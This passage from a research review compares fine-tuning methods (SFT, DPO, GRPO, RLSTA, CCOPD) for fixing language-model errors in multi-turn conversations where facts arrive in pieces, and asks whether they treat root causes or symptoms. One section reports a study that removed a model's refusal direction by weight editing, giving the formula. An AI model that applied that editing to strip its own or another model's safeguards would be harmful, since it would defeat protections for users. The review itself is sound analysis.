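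On maths, GRPO again does better than SFT, which gains nothing. On the five other task families, SFT raises the average by 9 points and GRPO lowers it by 2. Nearly nine tenths of SFT's gain comes from Actions and Database. CCOPD does best on both maths and the average of the other tasks, though SFT beats it by a point on Actions.

OPSD's result is weak even though its teacher, like CCOPD's, scores text that the student has written, so training on the model's own replies can't by itself explain CCOPD's success. It seems to matter that CCOPD's teacher reads the same facts as the student in a clearer form, rather than a solution that the student can't see.

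GRPO did improve the model on some tasks given in one message. Its score on Code rose from 61.7 to 74.8 when all the shards were given together, but stayed at about 33 when they were spread over several turns, so the gap between the two settings widened.

SFT carried over to other tasks and GRPO did not. One possible reason is that the reference solutions used for SFT always start from the facts and never refer to the model's earlier replies. A habit of starting again from the facts would help most on Actions, where deleting the model's earlier replies also helped most in a test by Zheng and colleagues. GRPO rewarded only a correct number, so the model may have learned habits that are useful mainly for arithmetic.

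But starting again should also help with maths, where SFT brought no gain. The same training raised the model's accuracy on full maths prompts from 90.2 to 93.3 per cent, which counts against the possibility that the reference solutions were too brief for it to imitate. None of these explanations fits all the results, and Lin and colleagues did not run experiments to distinguish between them.

The model may matter as much as the method. CCOPD raised Qwen3-4B's maths score by only 1.7 points but its average on the other tasks by 15.9. This looks more like SFT's pattern of gains on the larger model than CCOPD's. For Llama 3.1 8B, CCOPD raised the maths score by 7.0 points and the average on the other tasks by 9.3.

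Chance may also play a part. The test had 103 maths problems, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for CCOPD's gain of 16.6 points runs from 6.8 to 26.2. An interval of the same width around GRPO's gain of 9 points would just include zero.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Both found that GRPO did better than SFT on maths. Chen and colleagues report results for both methods on only one task the models weren't trained on, code, where GRPO scored slightly higher than SFT on average but lower on one of the four models. They don't report either method's results on Actions or Database, the tasks that produced most of the reversal.

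### A third comparison, with much smaller gains

Zheng and colleagues tested MAIGO, their method for training early replies as well as the last one, against SFT, GRPO and RLSTA. They trained a separate version of the model for each of four tasks (Math, Actions, Database and Code), so this comparison doesn't depend on how well maths training carries over to other tasks. Every method had 100 training steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four training runs.

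| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, full prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, sharded | Qwen2.5-3B, full prompt | Qwen2.5-3B, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT | 77.5 | 53.0 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 46.1 |
| RLSTA | 79.4 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 47.9 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 58.2 |

SFT, GRPO and RLSTA rank in the same order as in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the gains are far smaller. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B on sharded maths, so those results can be compared directly. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

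| Method | Gain in Chen and colleagues' study | Gain in Zheng and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| GRPO | 16.5 | 2.7 |
| RLSTA | 21.9 | 6.5 |

RLSTA gained less than a third as much in another group's test as in its developers' own. The fixed number of training steps may have limited the RL methods. In Lin and colleagues' training records, SFT levelled off after about 150 steps, while GRPO needed about 400 to reach its main range of rewards. However, steps are not equivalent across studies, because the number of conversations per step varies. The tests also used different simulated users, and Zheng and colleagues trained only small add-on sets of parameters.

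The results for SFT are even harder to reconcile. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on Actions, its sharded accuracy rose from 17.8 to 18.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on maths, and its Actions score rose by nearly 27 points.

A third result suggests that the model's early replies make a difference. In *Found in Conversation*, Tianlang Chen and colleagues took models that had already learned from maths to wait for missing facts, then gave them brief SFT on final answers for Actions, using 45 to 67 examples. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 42.4 per cent before any training to 85.0. SFT on final answers may work well when the earlier replies contain no premature calls. That can't be the full explanation, since Lin and colleagues did not train the early replies in their conversations.

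### Weak baselines for RLAAR and CollabLLM

Ming Li and colleagues compared RLAAR, which rewards correct answers and abstention, with SFT on text from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported sharded accuracy as a percentage of accuracy when all the shards arrive in one message. For Qwen3-8B, this percentage was 62.6 before training, 62.7 after SFT and 75.1 after RLAAR. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 54.6, 55.0 and 76.4.

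This result is weak evidence of what SFT can do with well-chosen data, because the student learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which loses a larger share of its accuracy over several turns than Qwen3-8B did before training. Gemini's ratio on these tasks was only 56.6. Qwen3-8B's ratio barely changed after SFT because its average accuracy fell in both settings, from 50.6 to 47.9 per cent in sharded conversations and from 80.9 to 75.9 per cent when the task came in one message. SFT improved correct abstention from 33.5 to 49.0 per cent, but RLAAR reached 73.4.

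A larger model was a poor teacher in *Found in Conversation* too. Ordinary distillation from Llama 3.1 8B lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on sharded maths from 39.2 to 30.7 per cent, whereas self-distillation after SFT raised it to 60.4 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also compared RLSTA with the published results for RLAAR on Qwen2.5-7B. The averages were close, but RLSTA kept more of the one-message performance on Math (100 per cent, compared with 95) and Actions (69 and 53), while RLAAR kept more on Database (87 and 69) and Code (70 and 60). RLAAR's training data included code, which may explain its lead there. Because the RLAAR figures came from another paper, small differences in the tests could explain some of these gaps.

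Chen and colleagues ran their own test of CollabLLM, which rewards replies that lead to better conversations, on Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The table shows accuracy in sharded conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average number of tokens.

| Model | Maths | Maths, tokens | Code | Code, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | .443 | 320 | .223 | 360 |
| CollabLLM | .433 | 295 | .214 | 322 |
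| RLSTA | .654 | 374 | .309 | 339 |

CollabLLM shortened the conversations but did not improve accuracy. In this test, the user eventually supplies every fact whether or not the model asks, so good questions help little. Learning to ask questions did not help the model combine facts that arrived one at a time, though this is consistent with CollabLLM's success with human writers.

### Other tasks, other winners

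Several comparisons outside the sharded benchmark keep more conditions equal, and their results depend on the task. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a chatbot to hold therapy conversations with simulated patients. DPO and GRPO started from the same model and used the same reward, patient profiles and conversation length, and about the same number of judged conversations. GRPO scored best overall, but DPO scored best on pacing, one of the qualities rated on a cognitive therapy scale. SFT on single replies did not improve the overall score, but its training data came from a different source. *TherapyGym* warns against concluding that GRPO is better in general.

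*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison for spoken dialogue, in which the model can listen and talk at the same time. With the reward held fixed, GRPO beat a DPO-style method on most measures, such as giving way when the user interrupts. On one test of interruptions, GRPO scored 100 per cent, while DPO and SFT both scored 93.3 per cent. DPO was slightly better on a few measures, including the timing of replies in one dataset. However, these results concern timing and are little evidence of whether a model can revise an answer.

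DPO did best on a task closer to the problem in sharded conversations. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answer from a text they are given when it conflicts with what they learned earlier. Five versions of GRPO improved the score by only .004 to .036 on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT on examples of such conflicts produced moderate gains, and DPO produced the largest gains in every comparison. DPO scored nearly perfectly on questions like those in its training data.

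In that experiment, the preferred answer followed the text and the rejected one didn't, so the difference between them could match the skill being taught. Chen and colleagues' pairs also differed in how the replies began. This may be why DPO did so much better here, though the tasks are too different to be sure. The tests also didn't involve facts arriving over several turns.

The quality of the rejected examples also mattered in *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper. It compared GRPO, DPO and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation, another method that trains on pairs) on grid navigation and a racing game with shared control. DPO and CPO could make the model worse when the rejected examples weren't valid examples of bad behaviour. They also had difficulty recovering several different ways of acting from the original model. Adding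 a term that kept GRPO close to example behaviour, much as SFT does, made it more robust in some of the multi-turn settings. Combining approaches may therefore be safer than using one alone, but moves in a game differ greatly from replies to a user.

*TurnWise* (2026) instead measured how much multi-turn data adds to SFT and to DPO. It cut off the extra conversations after one or four user messages. The table shows scores on the paper's multi-turn chat test and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

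| Training | Multi-turn chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0 | 81.3 |
| … with extra data, one turn | 16.9 | 73.0 |
| … with extra data, up to four turns | 21.3 | 75.6 |
| DPO | 37.4 | 82.6 |
| … with extra data, one turn | 38.6 | 83.4 |
| … with extra data, up to four turns | 39.3 | 83.7 |

The extra data more than doubled SFT's score on multi-turn chat, but SFT made about 60 per cent of that gain even when each conversation contained only one turn. It also lost several points on IFEval. DPO gained much less from the data but lost no points on IFEval. The large gap between the SFT and DPO rows doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, since developers usually apply it to a model that has already been through SFT.

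### Small models, split benchmarks and one setting per method

The comparisons on sharded tasks all use small models, and those that include GRPO use none larger than 8 billion parameters. The largest model trained in any of these studies is Phi-4, with 14 billion, in *Found in Conversation*. Self-distillation still worked at that size, raising accuracy on sharded maths from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent, but Tianlang Chen and colleagues did not train Phi-4 with GRPO or DPO for comparison. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a larger model did not make up for a lack of training. Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1 over all six task families after CCOPD, while the untrained Qwen3-14B averaged 44.9. It is unknown how the methods would rank on a model many times larger.

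Each conversation is also artificial, made by splitting a benchmark task with a known answer into pieces. Much of the training data comes from a single collection of school maths problems, GSM8K. This setup favours methods that need a verifier or a full prompt, because every example has both. A developer working with real conversations might have neither, and might have only recorded dialogues or users' complaints to train on.

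Finally, the main comparisons report a single set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each method. Chen and colleagues used learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for GRPO and RLSTA. Zheng and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps, although the methods learn at different speeds. Lin and colleagues were more careful in one respect. They trained each method until it reached its main performance range and kept the version that did best on 102 separate maths problems. But a poor choice of learning rate or penalty can also make a method do badly. In all three studies, the method that came first on average was the researchers' own, which they had the most reason to tune.

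## Do these methods treat symptoms and leave the cause in place?

Chen and colleagues claim that RLSTA treats the root cause, contextual inertia, as well as raising scores. They argue that SFT, DPO and ordinary RL rely on supervision from outside the model and so don't address what goes wrong inside it. They also argue that training a model to abstain or ask questions only avoids the situations in which the fault would show.

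This matters in practice, because a fault that training has only covered up could return in an unfamiliar kind of conversation or after further training. But the argument combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- The improvement is tied to the format of the training conversations.
- The process that led the model astray still exists after training, and something else masks it.
- The feedback used in training comes from outside the model.

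Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose training teaches a model to list the user's facts before every final answer. That habit could help on every kind of task, yet an old wrong answer might still influence the model as much as before whenever it skips the list. Training could also remove that influence completely but help only with maths, if failures on code have a different cause.

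The source of the feedback doesn't determine whether training fixes the cause of a fault or only its symptoms. A verifier is outside the model, but RL with a verifier can change any weight in the model, including those responsible for the fault. A model that learns from its own answers to full prompts may still learn only to work around the fault. The source of the feedback also doesn't distinguish the methods in Chen's comparison very well, because the main version of RLSTA uses a verifier, while SFT and DPO used correct answers to the full prompt, apparently written by the model itself.

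### New tasks and new kinds of conversation

Training on one kind of conversation and testing on another can show whether an improvement is tied to its format. In the comparisons already described, SFT on maths carried over to tool use and database queries on one model, but GRPO didn't. When the user corrected facts, SFT and DPO lowered scores, while GRPO nearly matched RLSTA.

The training data for all of these methods included corrections, though. For the Qwen models, they appeared in 100 of the 500 training histories. SFT and DPO therefore failed on a kind of conversation that was in their training data, which is a different problem from failing to generalise.

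Chen and colleagues tested RLSTA on two formats not in its training data. In one, the user gives a series of wrong facts and then corrects them all. In the other, the user corrects each wrong fact before giving the next. The table shows percentage accuracy on maths problems.

| Model | Corrections at the end, before | Corrections at the end, after | Immediate corrections, before | Immediate corrections, after |
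|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.6 | 66.5 | 47.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | 79.4 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 85.8 | 61.5 | 86.3 |

RLSTA improved results in every case, but Qwen2.5-7B gained 22.6 points in one format and 5.8 in the other. The benefit of a method aimed at the supposed root cause can evidently depend on format too. The test did not include SFT, DPO or GRPO, so it can't show whether they depend more on format.

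Lin and colleagues tested CCOPD more strictly by using different tasks for training and testing. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 conversations from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. None of the training conversations involved maths, yet accuracy on sharded maths problems rose from 65.9 to 76.7 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from training on 6,000 maths conversations. CCOPD therefore teaches something more general than how to do arithmetic, although the training and test conversations were both sharded.

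### Looking for the fault after training

Planting a mistake in the conversation history tests more directly whether old answers still mislead a model. CCOPD almost eliminated the damage from such mistakes, but Lin and colleagues report this test only for the untrained model and the CCOPD model. Chen and colleagues likewise measured inertia after training only for RLSTA, by having GPT-4o compare the text of successive replies. Models trained with SFT or GRPO might have shown some of the same change, so we can't conclude that ordinary fine-tuning left the fault in place.

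The available internal measurements don't establish whether these methods remove the cause. Lin's ratio of attention on the user's facts to attention on the model's own guesses rose after CCOPD, but it also rose when the untrained model was told to restate the goal before each reply. Because a prompt can raise the ratio without changing any weights, a higher ratio doesn't show that training has removed a fault.

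Lin and colleagues also measured how far the earlier replies shift the model's next-token probabilities from those it would give after the full prompt. This shift was smaller after CCOPD. However, CCOPD's loss penalises any distance from the full-prompt probabilities, so the result mainly confirms that training worked as designed.

A fairer test would treat all the methods alike:

1. In the untrained model, find the components that carry an old wrong answer into the final reply, and confirm their role by switching them off.
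2. Train copies of the model with SFT, DPO, GRPO and a method such as RLSTA, using the same histories.
3. Plant the same mistakes in each copy's history, and check whether those components still respond and still affect the answer.

If the components no longer respond to a planted mistake, training has probably removed that part of the process. If they respond but the model still answers correctly, something else is masking their effect. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting (2026)*, a study of why fine-tuned models lose earlier abilities, notes that research on models' inner workings rarely compares training objectives in this way.

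### One probe for SFT, DPO and GRPO

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* comes close to this design, but with single questions instead of dialogue. The researchers trained copies of one model with each method and measured how often they answered from a supplied text that contradicted what the model had learned earlier. DPO improved this behaviour most, SFT moderately and GRPO hardly at all, though most GRPO versions received no direct reward for it.

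The researchers switched off the model's attention heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most for the task. In the smallest model, which has 336 heads, seven of the original eight were still in the top eight after SFT or DPO, and all eight were after GRPO. In a model twice the size, every trained version they examined kept all eight. A different task, recalling a fact from memory, shared none of its top eight heads with this one, so the overlap isn't just due to some heads mattering for every task.

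They then computed a direction in the model's internal states before any training:

d = average state when the model follows the text − average state when it follows its memory

Adding a multiple of d to the untrained model's states made it follow the text more often and reproduced 35 per cent of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects. Subtracting d from the trained models' states lowered the share of answers that followed the text to 43 per cent for the DPO model and 27 per cent for the SFT model, compared with about 70 and 67 per cent when the researchers subtracted a random direction of the same size.

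So SFT and DPO seem to have improved the model largely by strengthening something it already had. This evidence is limited because subtracting d also made more of the answers unclear, and training could have created new processes elsewhere even though the heads and the direction stayed stable. The overlap for GRPO means little, because GRPO barely changed the behaviour.

The task partly resembles a sharded conversation, where the user's facts also compete with another source of answers. But in dialogue that source is the model's own earlier text, which different components of the model may process.

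### Following the same heads through training

The idea that fine-tuning can hide a behaviour without removing it predates RLSTA. According to *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing existing abilities, which remained recoverable. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) groups that study and one by Jain and colleagues (2024) with other work in which fine-tuning often strengthens, wraps or bypasses mechanisms already in the model. None of this work concerned sharded conversations, but it makes it reasonable to worry that fine-tuning could mask faults there too.

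Gupta's team studied a fault closer to dialogue, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a cue pointing to it. One of their four main cues is a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, much like a planted mistake in a conversation history. Another is a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B."

In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these switches across the four cues. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The important heads were largely the same for every cue. In two models, the researchers also selected heads without using one kind of cue, and resetting those heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the switches that cue caused.

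These heads were in place before any chat training. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained cues, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. This fits a common view, summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)*, that SFT mainly draws out abilities a model already has.

Gupta and colleagues could also follow the effect through successive training stages, because the developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 had published the intermediate models. From the DPO stage to the final RL stage, cues gained influence in 12 of 13 tests. They then ran the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from each stage with the other stage's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this swap moved its influence 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other model's level. This is good evidence that the change in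 attention caused much of the change in behaviour, which attention ratios alone can't establish.

The finding supports part of Chen's argument, that a standard sequence of SFT, DPO and RL can leave a fault in place and even make it worse. But that RL stage rewarded correct answers and instruction following, and it wasn't designed to make models resist misleading histories. GRPO on sharded conversations rewards the model for overcoming such histories. The heads also played only a modest role when models answered in their own words, so they may explain little of what happens in a longer conversation.

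### When behaviour returns but the edit remains

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, worked with a fault whose location they knew, because they had made it themselves. In five chat models, they found the direction d in the internal states associated with refusing harmful requests. They then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write along that direction, or in two models could do so only weakly. In its full form, the edit to a weight matrix W is

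W′ = W − d dᵀ W

where d has length 1. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 per cent. After ordinary SFT on a public dataset, it rose again to 61 per cent. The researchers estimate that only about one in a thousand of the training examples contained a refusal. The same training hardly changed the refusal rate of unedited models, so the rise was a recovery of the lost behaviour.

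The obvious explanation would be that SFT had undone the edit. To check, the researchers compared E, the change made by the edit, with U, the later change made by fine-tuning:

share of the edit reversed = − (U · E) / (E · E)

The dot multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. If the edit moved two weights by (−1, 0) and fine-tuning moved them by (0.005, 0.6), the share reversed would be 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, even though fine-tuning changed the second weight a lot. In the real models, fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79 per cent of the edit.

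A model can therefore regain a behaviour while the change that removed it remains almost intact in its weights. Similarly, a model might learn to handle sharded conversations while the original source of its errors persists. The analogy is limited, however, because Glass and colleagues didn't trace how refusal returned or test whether the edited direction still influenced it. The behaviour also involved single requests, and nobody knows of a comparable edit that causes chat models to make errors over several turns.

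The same study also used RLHF, and the refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent afterwards. The two runs used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that RL works differently from SFT.

### What counts as a change inside the model

A trained model can look almost unchanged or substantially changed, depending on how the change is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning (2026)* trained four copies of a small Gemma model on one task each. The internal states before and after SFT had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

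The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each internal state into features that are easier to interpret. Similarity measured in these features fell steeply and kept falling as training continued, and features unrelated to the task also changed. The autoencoder itself may account for part of the fall, since one built for the original model often represents a fine-tuned model less accurately.

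SFT may also change a model more than RL does. *SRFT* (2025) compared the two on maths problems, starting from the same model, and found that SFT shifted the probabilities of individual tokens much further, while RL left most of them nearly unchanged. But a small change could remove the cause of a problem or only hide its symptoms, so the size of the change doesn't show which of these happened.

### Is there a single cause to treat?

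Chen and colleagues define contextual inertia by the similarity between the final reply and the one before it. This describes the model's output, and although an internal process may well produce the similarity, their study doesn't identify one. Calling inertia the root cause and premature guessing a symptom is therefore partly a choice of starting point, since a wrong guess has to enter the history before a model can stick to it. Abstention prevents the guess, and RLSTA makes the model less likely to keep it. Only RLSTA can help when the user corrects a fact, but that doesn't mean it addresses a deeper cause in every conversation.

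The problem may also have several causes. Jinnan Li and colleagues looked inside a model for signs of harmful earlier replies and found patterns that differed from task to task. If a model fails at tool use and programming for different reasons, no method aimed at one internal fault can fix both.

RLSTA is GRPO with an extra reward for fitting the full prompt, so it is a poor example of a method that differs in kind from ordinary RL. Neither the verifier's reward nor the extra reward uses the model's internal states. Both change whatever weights make high-scoring replies more likely. If plain GRPO treats only symptoms, it isn't clear why adding the extra reward would make it treat the cause. The extra reward may just give the model more informative feedback.

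A change in behaviour may also be all that users need. If a model gives the right answer on new tasks, after corrections and despite planted mistakes, it matters little to them whether an old process survives in the weights. It would matter to a developer who plans to train the model further, because the experiments on refusal show that a small amount of opposing data can bring back a behaviour that an edit had suppressed. One could test for this by fine-tuning a repaired chat model on ordinary dialogues and then repeating the sharded tests, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report doing so.

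Suppressing a mechanism that spreads errors can also block useful information. Gupta and colleagues reduced one model's attention to a user's suggested answer to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75 per cent of the wrong answers the suggestion caused, but also 76 per cent of the improvement when the suggestion was right. A model that relied less on all its earlier replies would likewise lose some of the help they provide.

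### Changing the input instead of the model

Developers can also change the text the model receives without changing the model. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the user's information. In *recap*, an ordinary sharded conversation ends with an extra user message that restates every shard. In *snowball*, each new message repeats all the earlier shards and adds one, so a conversation with five shards includes 15 shard statements in total. The table shows average scores over Code, Database, Actions and Math.

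| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss (44 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 52 per cent for GPT-4o). Snowball recovered 31 and 18 per cent respectively. The paper puts snowball's benefit at 15 to 20 per cent, which matches only the GPT-4o result. Recap is unrealistic because software can't tell which of a real user's messages will be the last.

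Recap and CONCAT both put every shard in one message, but in recap that message follows the whole earlier conversation. Recap scores were 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o, even though recap gives the model an extra attempt. Forgetting or overlooking scattered facts can't easily explain this loss, since the model has just received all the facts together. Something in the earlier conversation, most likely the model's own replies, still lowers its scores.

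This suggests discarding the old conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation. ERGO (Mohammad Khalid and colleagues, 2025), short for entropy-guided resetting, automates a related idea by resetting the context before the model generates again. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Lin and colleagues list ERGO among methods that repair a conversation during use, but did not compare it with CCOPD.

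They did compare CCOPD with their two instructions, which leave the history in place. On sharded maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 72.8 per cent when told to restate the goal and 67.0 when told to check for missing facts, compared with 82.5 after CCOPD. Instructions alone were clearly weaker here, perhaps because the model still reads all its old guesses.

Replacing the earlier replies with neutral text worked much better, as did having a second copy of the model rewrite the conversation as one request. Both gave accuracy of about 80 per cent, but with only 103 problems, neither result is reliably different from CCOPD's. The quality of the rewriting also matters, as accuracy was only 68.0 per cent when the smaller Qwen3-4B did it.

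By Chen's standard, editing the input treats a symptom, because the model remains as easily misled as before. But it recovers most of the loss on these problems and doesn't require access to the model's weights. CCOPD took about 132 hours on a consumer graphics card and adds no computation to later replies, whereas a rewriting model has to run for every reply. Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text takes almost no computation, but it can delete a half-finished program or a calculation that the user still needs.
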